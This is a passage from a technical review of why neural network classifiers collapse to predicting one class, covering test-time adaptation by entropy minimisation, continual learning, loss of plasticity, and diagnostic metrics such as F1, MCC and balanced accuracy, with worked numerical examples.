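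Market studies contain clearer examples of collapse, but weaker evidence about its cause. *Machine Learning vs. Randomness* (2025) tested models that predict the direction of binary options. Before tuning, logistic regression, an LSTM and a small network trained for 30 epochs all predicted only "PUT", the majority class. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted both classes but were no more accurate than the majority baseline. The signal may have been weak or absent, or it may have cancelled out over time, and confusion matrices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

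Marchisio and colleagues used daily market data from 2018 to 2025 and always tested on days after the training period. Collapse became more common as they raised the gain a day needed to be labeled positive. The higher threshold made positive days rarer but didn't change the days or the measurements, so the increase in collapse is better evidence for an effect of imbalance than of drift.

Brain signals can change between recording sessions. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of four words a person was imagining. Accuracy was 26.0% when training and test data came from the same pool of sessions and 27.9% when the test used an unseen session, compared with 25% for guessing. Because accuracy was near chance even without a change of session, drift between sessions can't be the main explanation for the poor performance.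 In tests across participants, the classifier favoured some classes but did not collapse to one.

None of these studies shows that drift caused a network to collapse to the majority class. To test this directly, researchers could train the same network separately on two datasets with equal numbers of records and equal class frequencies, one from a stable period and one from a period when the relation between measurements and labels changed.

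## How further updates can deepen the collapse

Continuing to train a network on new records can help when its original training data are out of date, but some kinds of updating turn a slight bias towards one class into a complete collapse. The risk is greatest when the new records have no labels, because the training signal then comes from the network's own predictions.

### Training on confidence

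Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Its most common form is entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.693 when each has a probability of 0.5, 0.325 when one has a probability of 0.9, and zero when one has a probability of 1. Each update lowers the average entropy of the network's predictions for the latest batch, on the theory that confident predictions are more often right. But entropy is calculated without labels, so a network can reach the lowest possible entropy by giving every input the same class with a probability of 1.

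A two-class example shows how a preference for one class can grow. Let *z* be a record's log-odds of A and *p* its probability of A. Lowering the entropy changes *z* by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)z, which has the same sign as *z*, so each record moves further towards the class it already favours. Suppose that updates can change only the output bias, which all records share. If 120 records have log-odds of 1 and 80 have log-odds of −1, their average effect on the bias is proportional to 0.2 × 0.197 = 0.039 towards A. The bias therefore rises, and once it has risen by more than 1, every record favours A and raises the bias further. If the updates used labels, the bias would stop changing when the average predicted probability of A matched the frequency of A.

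If the log-odds were 3 and −3, the bias would stop after rising by only about 0.35, and no label would change. Records with confident predictions have little effect on the bias, and those that the rising bias brings closer to the boundary oppose the rise more strongly. The procedure can therefore deepen the collapse when the classes overlap but do no harm when they are well separated. Real methods also adjust scales, which can move the two groups apart, so this example may exaggerate the danger.

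### When the shift creates the lean

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) studied this process in networks trained to tell normal tissue from tumour tissue in microscope images from one hospital. They adapted the networks to images from another hospital, which used different stains and scanners. They used Tent, a standard method that minimises entropy by changing only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers. Tent doesn't change the final classifier, so the boundary between the classes stays fixed.

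The table gives their results for a network trained at hospital 2, along with two tests on corrupted photographs from a set with 1,000 classes.

| New data | Class | True share | Predicted share before adaptation | Predicted share after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with mild noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
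| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation brought the model's predictions close to the true class frequencies at hospital 4, but made it stop predicting tumours altogether at hospital 5. The predictions already favoured one class at both hospitals before adaptation, but much more strongly at hospital 5.

Nielen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the features fall. In the failed case, the shift had moved the features of more than half the tumour images across the fixed boundary to the side the classifier labels normal. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, so entropy minimisation pulls this mixed group of tumour and normal images into a tighter cluster. This draws in more tumour images from near the boundary, so the next update starts with a stronger bias toward normal, and the process repeats until every image gets the same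 label.

Earlier work had attributed the collapse to a few images with unusually large gradients. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked the images by the size of their initial gradients and adapted the network separately on different parts of the ranking. Which part they used made almost no difference, both where adaptation worked and where it failed. They conclude that the large gradients seen just before a collapse are an effect of it.

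The hospital dataset has 455,954 images, split equally between the two classes, so neither a small sample nor class imbalance can explain the collapse. The model favoured the class whose region the shifted features entered. In an unbalanced problem, that class could be the majority or the minority.

### Why one leading class takes everything

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove in three steps what happens once every input in a batch has the same top class.

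1. Entropy is the average of −ln p_k over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. None of these terms can be smaller than −ln p_max, where p_max is the largest probability, so H is at least −ln p_max. Rearranging gives p_max ≥ exp(−H).
2. If every input ranks the same class first, p_max is that class's probability on every input. Its average probability over the batch is therefore at least the average of exp(−H).
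3. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average of exp(−H) is at least exp(−average H).

The leading class's average probability is therefore at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy that training minimises. This probability is at least 0.72 when L is 0.325 and at least 0.945 when L is 0.056, and it approaches one as L approaches zero.

Kang and Guo also show that a step that lowers the entropy of an input's prediction raises its top logit more than any other, so the predicted class stays the same. This result assumes that each input's logits can change independently of the other inputs' logits. A real update changes weights that all the inputs share, so it could reorder the classes for some of them.

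The proof starts from a model that gives every record the same label. Weak evidence can produce nearly that state even when training works correctly. In the bell-curve example with a difference of 0.2, about 98% of records would already be labelled A when entropy minimisation began.

A lower threshold may help before adaptation, if the scores still vary enough, but it may no longer help afterwards. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, examined a network that had collapsed under Tent and found that its internal features no longer depended on the image. If only the output bias had changed, the scores would have kept their order, and subtracting that change would have restored the old predictions. Because the features had become constant, the old predictions could be recovered only by going back to a saved copy of the network.

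The failure can come late and suddenly. Han and colleagues adapted networks to 15 kinds of image corruption in a row without resetting them. One method treated the network's own predicted labels as true. Its error rate stayed below 54% for the first nine corruptions, then jumped to 93.8% on the tenth and was at least 98.5% on the last five. Another method, Tent, remained stable on the same sequence, but Han and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, which also limits how far it can adapt.

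Kang and Guo tested seven networks that classify images by comparing them with written class names. Corrupting the images made their features more alike, and Tent then collapsed on at least some corruptions in six of the seven networks. In those cases, it assigned on average between 61% and 96% of images to a single class that made up 10% of them.

### Remedies and what they assume about class frequencies

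Some methods skip inputs whose predictions look unreliable. This can help because many of the skipped inputs lie near the decision boundary, where wrongly labelled inputs are concentrated. But Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZeroSiam* that a constant output still minimises entropy on the remaining inputs. Skipping also wastes data when there are few records.

Nielen and colleagues keep every input but weight it by its predicted class. The weighted loss for one input is

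H(p) / (K × recent share of predictions for its predicted class)

where *K* is the number of classes. At hospital 5, the initial 85:15 split would give each image labelled normal a weight of 0.59 and each image labelled tumour a weight of 3.33, so the two groups would have equal total weight. In the output-bias example with log-odds of 1 and −1, the same rule makes the opposing pushes cancel at the start.

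On the hospital images, balanced accuracy for one type of network, averaged over all 20 pairs of hospitals, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with reweighting. Tent fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs, while reweighting never collapsed.

Reweighting improved the ranking of the images much less. Over four medical datasets, it raised the same type of network's balanced accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average but its AUC by only 0.002. Much of the benefit therefore came from moving images across the decision boundary, not from scoring tumours more reliably above normal tissue.

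Reweighting corrects for unequal predictions even when the true class frequencies are unequal. Suppose 180 of 200 new records are A's, and the network gets 90% of each class right. It labels 36 records B, of which 18 are actually A's. Reweighting makes each record labelled B count about 4.6 times as much as one labelled A, so the updates put extra weight on making the network more confident in its B labels, half of which are wrong.

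This weakness appeared in a test on photographs ordered so that each batch came mostly from one class. One network's accuracy was 39.8% without adaptation and 53.0% with Tent. Reweighting reached only 42.2% when it estimated the predicted shares mainly from the last few batches, but 56.2% with a slower-moving average. A run of one class changes the slower average less, so the method is less likely to treat the run as a bias. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can become less accurate when class frequencies shift.

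The method can work even when class frequencies are unequal. In a separate test with severe imbalance, it reached a balanced accuracy of about 54%, compared with 45.7% for Tent. But balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether the predicted class shares matched the true ones.

Kang and Guo instead try to estimate the true shares. Before any updates, their method records how the model ranks the classes for each input in the first few batches. Ranks are less sensitive than probabilities to the bias that corruption causes. The method turns these ranks into a reference distribution, and its loss combines the average entropy with a penalty for moving the average prediction away from that reference. They prove that with a strong enough penalty, the best solution gives every class some probability, even if all the predictions in a batch are identical.

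On corrupted photographs from ten equally common classes, the method was 79.46% accurate, almost the same as the 79.55% it achieved when given the true frequencies. However, the method smooths the reference so heavily that, with ten or more classes, the most common class in the reference can be at most about 17% more common than the rarest. The reference therefore suits a balanced test but cannot represent a stream in which one class is several times as common as another. The method also needs a memory of past inputs when inputs of the same class arrive close together, as they often do in data recorded over time.

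Two other remedies make no direct assumption about class frequencies. Chen and colleagues add a small layer to the network and minimise the entropy of its output, while penalising departures from the original prediction. Han and colleagues hide parts of each image and train the network to give similar predictions for the full and partly hidden versions, but with more confidence for the full one. The second method needs inputs with parts it can hide, and a record of only a few measurements may not have any.

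Most of these experiments started from networks trained on large datasets. The smallest medical dataset had 1,146 brain scans, and no method improved balanced accuracy on it by more than 1.5 percentage points. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to the original network being weak. Chen and colleagues warn that a weaker network provides less reliable gradients and is more likely to collapse. Entropy minimisation would probably work poorly on a network trained on 200 records.

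### Following the latest labels

Training on labeled data removes the feedback loop, but the order of the data still matters. If a network learns from records in time order, its output biases follow the class frequencies of the most recent batches.

In the dataset described earlier, 80 of the first 100 records are A's but only 40 of the last 100 are. Suppose a network with only two output biases learns from these records one at a time, in order, and gives A a probability of 0.8 after the first half. With a learning rate of 0.1, that probability falls below 0.5 after about 30 more records and ends near 0.4. The network then always predicts B, although A's are still the majority in the full dataset. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of A is still about 0.67 at the end, so the network always predicts A.

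So a network that always predicts one class can settle on the recent majority instead of the overall one. This may help if the next records resemble the latest ones, but it hurts accuracy as soon as the class frequencies change back.

*Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme form of this bias. A network was trained on 100 classes of photographs in ten stages, each with ten new classes. After ordinary training, it assigned every test image to one of the ten latest classes. Mixing stored examples from earlier stages into each batch reduced that share to about 38%, but only 10% of the test images belonged to those classes.

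Changes outside the output biases may also contribute. According to *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026), training on new classes moves the existing decision boundaries towards those classes, and gradients from new tasks can overwrite features used to recognize the old classes.

To separate the class frequencies from the rest of the prediction, Huang and colleagues add the logarithm of each class's recent frequency to its logit before computing the training loss. In the second half of the example, this adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds of B. A network whose biases favour neither class would then give B an average probability of 60%, so the gradient on its biases would be zero. At prediction time, the network omits the added logarithms and treats the classes as equally common.

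The method estimates recent class frequencies from a sliding window of batches. Shortening the window makes the estimates respond faster to change but also makes them noisier. The theory applies only under pure label shift, so the correction won't help if a measurement that used to indicate one class starts to indicate another.

### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated training can also cause loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning anything new, even with correct labels. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from primacy bias. A network that has lost plasticity struggles to reduce its loss on new training data, whereas one with primacy bias may fit the new data but generalises poorly because of what it learned earlier.

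A network's ability to keep learning depends strongly on how abruptly the data change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on images of digits with random labels, and replaced all the labels at the start of each task. The network fitted the first tasks perfectly, but after 50 tasks its accuracy on the training images was no better than guessing. They then made the change gradual by shifting each label in steps, first from the old label to equal probabilities for all classes, and then to the new label. With steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout, while steps of 50% helped less.

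Liu and Mou's explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while an abrupt change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. How much accuracy the network loses also depends on the task. When they shuffled the pixels of the images instead of the labels, test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 abrupt changes. A network trained once on 200 records has not gone through a comparable series of changes, but one retrained every week from the previous week's weights might have.

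Chance-level accuracy doesn't show that a network always predicted the same label. With ten equally common labels, a network that did so would be right 10% of the time, but so would one that picked labels at random. Liu and Mou report accuracy, not how often the network predicted each label.

In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) found that as networks lost accuracy over a long series of two-class image tasks, most of their hidden units became inactive on nearly all inputs. If every unit in a layer were inactive on every input, the later layers would always receive the same values and the output would be constant, but a few active units could be enough to prevent that. Adjusting each unit's threshold to keep it active on a moderate share of inputs preserved accuracy at least as well as periodically resetting units.

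In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) give a more general, theoretical account of loss of plasticity, in which gradient descent becomes trapped in regions of the weight space that it can't leave. They argue that processes that help a network generalise on fixed data, such as compressing its features, can also lead it into these regions.

The closest link to constant outputs is also theoretical. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) construct a network with one hidden layer and output weights of zero, and give it a task with two equally common classes. The network assigns every input a probability of 0.5, so its loss is ln 2, the same as for the optimal constant solution. The hidden features vary from input to input, but each hidden unit has the same average for both classes, so the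 gradient on the output weights is zero. The gradient on the hidden weights is also zero because it passes through the output weights, which are zero. Training on the full dataset therefore never changes the network.

This proves that a network can be stuck at a constant output while its features still look healthy, but not that repeated training produces such a network. Wang and colleagues call the construction stylised, and none of the experiments above directly links loss of plasticity to constant outputs. Even the constructed network might move away from the constant output with small-batch training, because the gradients cancel only over the full dataset. With random hidden weights and a wide enough hidden layer, a single training step can remove almost all of the loss, so in this case restarting from random weights would work where further full-batch updates would not.

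## How to detect a collapse and find its cause

Weak evidence, stalled training, changing data and faulty updates can all make a network give every record the same label. Telling these causes apart starts with counting the predictions, then looking at the scores, losses and internal features behind them.

### Counting predictions in each period

A useful report includes at least the number of times the network predicted each label, the confusion matrix (a table of true labels against predicted labels), and the accuracy of the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common training label. If the test data span several periods, the report should include all three for each period, because pooled results can hide a collapse.

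Suppose a test set has 60 A's and 40 B's, and a network labels the first half A and the second half B.

| Test records | A's labelled A | A's labelled B | B's labelled A | B's labelled B | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 35 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Last 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| All 100 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 0.60 |

Within each period, the network predicts only one label. The pooled results don't show this, because across all periods it predicts each label 50 times and has a balanced accuracy of 0.60. This could happen if the network is repeatedly retrained on the latest labels, or if its inputs have drifted across the decision boundary.

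The baseline matters as much as the counts, because the wrong one can make a result look better than it is. In *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* (2026), classifiers used forecasts of neural activity to identify which of 16 combinations of visual contrast had been shown. They looked about six times better than random guessing, which would be right 6.25% of the time. But always guessing the most common combination, no stimulus at all, was right 26.1% of the time. After the classifiers were retrained with balanced class weights, the new method was no longer more accurate than a simpler one, though its balanced accuracy was still 1.9 percentage points higher.

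A report should also catch decisions that are almost constant. *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of several enzyme classes apply to a molecule. One class applied in 80.09% of the 14,096 test cases. The model answered "yes" for that class in every test case but one, and its accuracy was 80.09%. A check for exactly zero "no" answers would have missed this model, but the 2% and 98% limits that Marchisio and colleagues use would have flagged it.

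### What common measures give for a constant decision

The next table compares three ways of labelling the same 60 A's and 40 B's. The middle column shows results for random labels, calculated from their average counts.

| Measure | Always A | Random labels, 60% of them A | 70% of each class right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| F1 on A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
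| F1 on B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Macro F1 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0/0, usually reported as 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Geometric mean of class accuracies | 0 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of predictions of that class that are right) with recall (the share of its members that the network finds). In counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of members found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number missed. Always predicting A finds all 60 A's with 40 false alarms, so F1 on A is 120/160, or 0.75. It finds no B's, so F1 on B is 0, and macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.375.

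F1 computed only on the majority class hides the failure because the formula doesn't count correctly labelled B's. In the table, the constant decision scores slightly higher than a network that gets 70% of each class right. For any constant decision, F1 on the predicted class is 2p/(1 + p), where *p* is that class's share of the test set, so the enzyme model scores 0.89 on its common class.

F1 can change a great deal depending on which class is treated as positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which switching the positive class raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 with the same predictions. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on a paraphrase task scored by F1 and list its majority baseline as 0.75. Someone who expected a collapsed run to score 0.5 could mistake one on this task for a success.

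Macro F1 reveals when a network always predicts the same class, but a network can raise it by varying its predictions without learning anything. Random labels score 0.50, well above the 0.375 for a constant prediction. Guessing at random doesn't raise balanced accuracy. The geometric mean of the two class accuracies (the square root of their product) falls to 0 when the network misses one class completely. *CARE* (2026) uses it alongside balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation to detect one-sided predictions.

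The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

With A as the positive class, the constant decision has TP = 60, FP = 40 and no true or false negatives. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the last bracket of the denominator, which counts the predictions of B, so the formula gives 0/0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) handles this case by replacing the zero counts of true and false negatives with a tiny number ε. The numerator becomes 20ε and the denominator approximately 693√ε, so the ratio is about 0.029√ε, which approaches 0 as ε does.

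The software library scikit-learn also returns 0 in this case, according to Baygin and colleagues. An MCC of 0 can therefore mean either a constant decision or random labels, so a reader also needs the prediction counts. Near a collapse, a single prediction can also change the MCC noticeably. When the network labels just one of the 100 records B, its MCC is 0.12 if that label is right and −0.08 if it is wrong.

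Other measures can be undefined too. The precision for B is 0/0 when the network never predicts B, and scikit-learn returns 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on a setting. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes a similar problem for recall, which is undefined when a class is absent from the test data. If 40% of records are B's, about 8% of five-record periods contain no B's, so balanced accuracy is undefined for those periods too.

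### How much the measures vary by chance

If a network gets a share *a* of the A's right and a share *b* of the B's, the standard error of its balanced accuracy on this test set is

½ √[a(1 − a)/60 + b(1 − b)/40]

For a network that labels records at random with equal probability, the standard error is 0.051, so about 95% of such networks would score between 0.40 and 0.60. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 650 test records with the same class mix. A network that gives every record the same label has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its standard error is zero and its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 on every test set that contains both classes. A score of exactly 0.500 is therefore a reason to check the prediction counts.

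Modest skill is hard to detect with so few records. For the bell-curve measurement with a difference of 0.5, the most accurate rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.57, with a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% range of 0.49 to 0.65. The 40 B's account for about 70% of the variance, and changing the prediction for one B moves the score by 1.25 percentage points. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) warns that no method of calculating intervals can make up for a shortage of minority cases.

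A network and the majority baseline differ only on the records that the network labels B, so only those records matter when comparing them. Suppose the network labels 20 records B and is right about 12. Its accuracy is 64%, compared with the baseline's 60%, but 20 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. The network would need about 15 correct out of 20 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for comparing two classifiers on the same records, formalises this comparison.

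These calculations assume that the records are independent, but records from neighbouring days often aren't. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 700 measurements from ten people. Treating the measurements as independent gave a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.829 to 0.881, while resampling whole people gave 0.677 to 0.916. For time series, resampling blocks of neighbouring records similarly accounts for the dependence between them.

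Each interval also describes a single trained network. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) calculates an interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for a classifier that gets 57 of 60 test cases right, and notes that the interval doesn't cover differences between training runs. Because some collapses depend on the random seed, it's worth training several copies with different seeds and reporting how many collapse.

### Whether the scores vary

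If the predicted labels are constant, the next step is to check the logits. For two classes, this means calculating the difference between the two logits for each test record, then the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard deviation is zero apart from rounding, the network has a constant output.

Probabilities are less reliable for this check because they can saturate. Logit differences of 20 and 30 both give a probability of exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the output can look constant even when the logits still rank the records.

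If the logits vary, AUC measures whether they rank the records usefully. With 60 A's and 40 B's, logits unrelated to the labels have an AUC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of test sets, so a value of 0.57 is weak evidence of skill. Each period also needs its own AUC, because a relation between logits and labels that reverses over time can give a pooled AUC near 0.5.

Some of the market networks of Marchisio and colleagues produced varying scores but always predicted the same class. Six of the ten leading configurations for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had AUCs between 0.570 and 0.576, but an MCC of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Those AUCs are probably too high, because they come from the best of about a thousand configurations. In a retest of a shortlist over several time periods, the best configuration for the S&P 500 had an average AUC of 0.528.

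### What the network learned from its training records

The training loss helps distinguish a network that never used its inputs from one that used them but failed on new data. The benchmark is the label entropy, which is the loss from predicting the class frequencies for every input. If 60% of the labels are A and 40% are B, it is 0.673. The comparison requires the cross-entropy without any penalty term, computed with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) turned off. If class weights make the two classes count equally, the benchmark is 0.693.

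- A loss near 0.673 means that the network has gained almost nothing from the inputs. This can happen even when training works. With a difference of 0.2 between the class means, the best possible loss is about 0.668, which is hard to tell from 0.673 on 200 records.
- A loss far below 0.673 means that the network has fitted its training records, so stalled training can't explain a collapse on new ones.
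- A loss that stays above 0.673 means that the network is doing worse than a constant. The learning rate may be too high, or the code may contain a mistake.

Plotting the loss separately for each class helps identify the cause. At the optimal constant solution, the loss is 0.511 on A's and 0.916 on B's. If the loss on B's rises towards 0.916 and then starts to fall, the network is passing through the minority initial drop and may only need more updates. If both losses stay at these values, either the signal is very weak or something is blocking training. If the loss on B's falls steadily in training but rises on held-out records, the network is memorising.

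Trying to overfit a few examples can show whether a collapse comes from a weak signal or from a fault that prevents the network from learning. The network is trained on five A's and five B's, all with different measurements, with all regularisation off, until the loss stops falling. A working network with enough hidden units should reach a loss close to zero. If the loss stays near 0.693, the lowest that a constant prediction can achieve on five of each, the fault is in the optimisation, the code or the data preparation.

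Success doesn't show that the measurements predict anything, because networks can memorise random labels too. The test also needs distinct inputs. If the only measurement is a yes/no answer, ten records contain at most two different inputs, and no network can separate records that have the same answer but different labels. The next step after a success is to turn the regularisation back on. If the loss returns to 0.693, the penalty is too strong for those records, and a weaker one is worth trying on the full dataset.

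### Where the signal disappears inside the network

When a network can't fit even a few examples, the gradient norm in each layer can show where training is blocked. Gradients vanished in the failed BERT runs and also in failed runs of RoBERTa and ALBERT. Small gradients in every layer are harder to interpret, because a network that has finished learning has them too, but its training loss will be low.

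Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the loss between the weights of failed and successful runs. The failed weights lay in a valley with a higher loss, and a barrier separated it from the valley of the successful weights. Restarting with a corrected optimiser may therefore work better than continuing a failed run.

The next step is to calculate the variance of each hidden feature across a set of records, layer by layer. The network loses the information about its input at the first layer where every feature stops varying.

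The collapsed autoencoder of Medina and Lam shows why the calculation needs care. The standard deviation of all its feature values pooled together was about 0.00001, so the total scatter (the average squared distance of the feature vectors from their mean) could be at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The scatter Medina and Lam measured directly was about 450 times smaller, so most of the pooled variation came from constant differences between features. They also report identical values for the total scatter and the scatter of the class averages. If exact, these values would mean that the classes were perfectly separated on a microscopic scale. Rounding error is more likely, and double-precision arithmetic would help to rule it out.

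The distance from the optimal constant solution summarises how far the final predictions depart from the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues calculate it for each input and then average the results. For one record it is

p_A ln(p_A/0.6) + p_B ln(p_B/0.4)

which is 0 when the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and 0.23 when it gives A a probability of 0.9. Rubruck and colleagues instead average the outputs first and compare that average with the constant solution. Their measure suits the study of early learning, but it can't identify a collapse by itself. A network that gave A a probability of 0.9 on half the records and 0.3 on the other half would have an average of exactly 0.6, and so a distance of zero. Averaging record by record gives 0.21.

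It helps to calculate this distance for both the training records and the newest records. If it is large for the training records and close to zero for the newest ones, the network learned to use its inputs but predicts the class frequencies when the inputs are unfamiliar.

### From findings to causes

The findings are most useful in combination. The table lists the most likely cause for each combination and a check that could confirm it.

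| Finding | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One label, but logits vary and AUC is clearly above 0.5 | Threshold too high for the evidence | Try other thresholds on separate validation data |
| Logits vary, AUC is near 0.5 and training loss is near the label entropy | Weak evidence, or relations that cancel over time | Fit a simple model to each period separately |
| AUC is above 0.5 in old periods and below 0.5 in recent ones | Concept shift | Compare each measurement's class averages by period |
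| Loss on the minority class was falling when training ended | Too few updates | Train for longer |
| Logits are constant, and gradients vanish in the lower layers | Stalled optimisation | Restart with other seeds and a lower learning rate |
| Logits are constant, and all weights are close to zero | Penalty too strong | Remove the penalty and retrain |
| Network can't fit ten distinct examples without regularisation | Faulty code or data, or stalled optimisation | Check that inputs and labels match, then inspect gradients and features |
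| Training loss is low, but new records all get one label | Memorisation, unfamiliar inputs or a change of input format | Test on held-out records from the training period |
| Predictions were varied until the network received updates | Faulty updating | Go back to a saved copy and compare |

A collapse can have several causes at once, so one matching row doesn't rule out the others. For example, a network with weak evidence may also have too strong a penalty. Removing the penalty would then make the scores vary without making them much more useful.

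### Shuffled labels and a simple model as controls

To see what the same training procedure produces when there is nothing to learn, you can shuffle the training labels randomly among records, train the network again, and measure its loss and AUC on the real held-out labels. Shuffling keeps the class frequencies but breaks the link between labels and measurements. If you repeat this 19 times, a network trained on the real labels would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating every shuffled version even if there were no link. If its result falls in the middle of theirs, the experiment has found no evidence of a usable link.

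When class frequencies change over time, labels should be shuffled only within each period. Otherwise the network trained on real labels may beat those trained on shuffled labels just by recognising the period. Labels of records that overlap in time should also be shuffled in blocks, because shuffling them individually makes the control too easy to beat.

A collapse in the shuffled runs does not indicate a fault. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) describes four classifiers trained on viral genetic sequences with increasing random corruption. When the corruption made the sequences effectively noise, all four, including a random forest and a neural network, assigned every sequence to one virus. The paper could not explain why they favoured that virus.

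The second control is a linear model, such as logistic regression, trained on the same records and tested on the same periods. With a light penalty, its training loss has a single lowest point, so a bad random start can't trap it. If it reaches an AUC of 0.65 and the network stays at 0.5, the measurements contain a usable signal and the problem is how the network trains. If both are near 0.5, weak evidence becomes a more likely cause, although a linear model would also miss relations that depend on combinations of measurements. A random forest can test for such relations.

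### The text-embedding study

Many of these checks apply to the income classifiers of Mattioli and colleagues, a detailed case of collapse. The researchers converted each survey record into a text embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They call a model collapsed on a test set if it predicts only one of the two labels. The collapse ratio is the share of training configurations that produce a collapsed model.

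For a fair comparison, the researchers used sets of configurations that did not collapse on the original survey tables. They also counted near-collapses, in which a model's accuracy is close to the share of the label it favours and its rates of predicting the other label, calculated separately for each true class, add up to less than about 0.1.

With an embedding model called e5, 34 of 96 network configurations (35%) collapsed on both California and Puerto Rico. With three other embedding models, 12, 31 and 33 configurations did. Seven collapsed with all four models.

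Mattioli and colleagues attribute the collapses to the quality of the embeddings. No collapses occurred on the original tables, which supports this, but the settings seem to matter too. All seven configurations that always collapsed used the highest of four learning rates and the higher of two dropout rates, a combination that only 12 of the 96 configurations had. That pattern suggests an optimisation problem, which training losses and gradient norms could confirm.

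Models that always predicted the lower income were 62.0% accurate in California and 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. A network trained on embeddings from a model called Linq did not collapse, but it was only 66.6% accurate in Puerto Rico. Its macro F1 there was higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.47 for always predicting the lower income.

The collapses also distorted a method for predicting how models will perform in a new place. Across many models, accuracy on the new data often rises linearly with accuracy on the original data, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Researchers measure its strength with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Collapsed models all have the same pair of accuracies, so they fall on a single point, and a line fitted to that point and the other models can have a high R² even if the other models show no trend.

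Suppose 34 collapsed models all score 62.0% in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico. The other 62 models average about 80% in both places, with standard deviations of 2 points in California and 5 in Puerto Rico and no correlation between the two. R² is then 0 for the 62 working models but about 0.54 for all 96. Removing the collapsed models before fitting the line solves this problem. Switching to macro F1 doesn't, because collapsed models also share a single pair of F1 scores.

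In another test, the researchers trained a network on e5 embeddings and then gave it embeddings from other language models. The network worked well on e5 embeddings, with 81.9% accuracy in California, but it labeled everyone lower-income in all six places tested when given Linq embeddings. The people and their incomes were the same, so only the format of the input had changed. A similar mismatch can occur when someone changes how a program scales or encodes its data. Comparing the range of each input before and after the change is a quick way to find it.

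With embeddings from a third model, SFR, the same network nearly collapsed in Alabama, where 31% of the test set had higher incomes. It gave the higher-income label to only 114 of 22,268 people, but 107 of those labels were right. The scores at the higher-income end of the range therefore still contained information, and the network's outputs varied even though its decisions were nearly constant.

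## What class weights and threshold changes can repair

When a network labels every record A, a common response is to make mistakes on B's count for more during training. With class reweighting, training minimises

L = (1/n) Σ ω(y_i) ℓ_i

where ω(y_i) is the weight for the label of record *i* and ℓ_i is its ordinary cross-entropy. Most people make the weight inversely proportional to the class frequency. With 120 A's and 80 B's, weights of 0.833 for A's and 1.25 for B's give each class half of the total.

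If the network gives every record the same probability *q* of being an A, the weighted loss is

−0.6 × 0.833 ln q − 0.4 × 1.25 ln(1 − q) = −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.5. Inverse-frequency weights therefore move the optimal constant solution from the class frequencies to equal probabilities.

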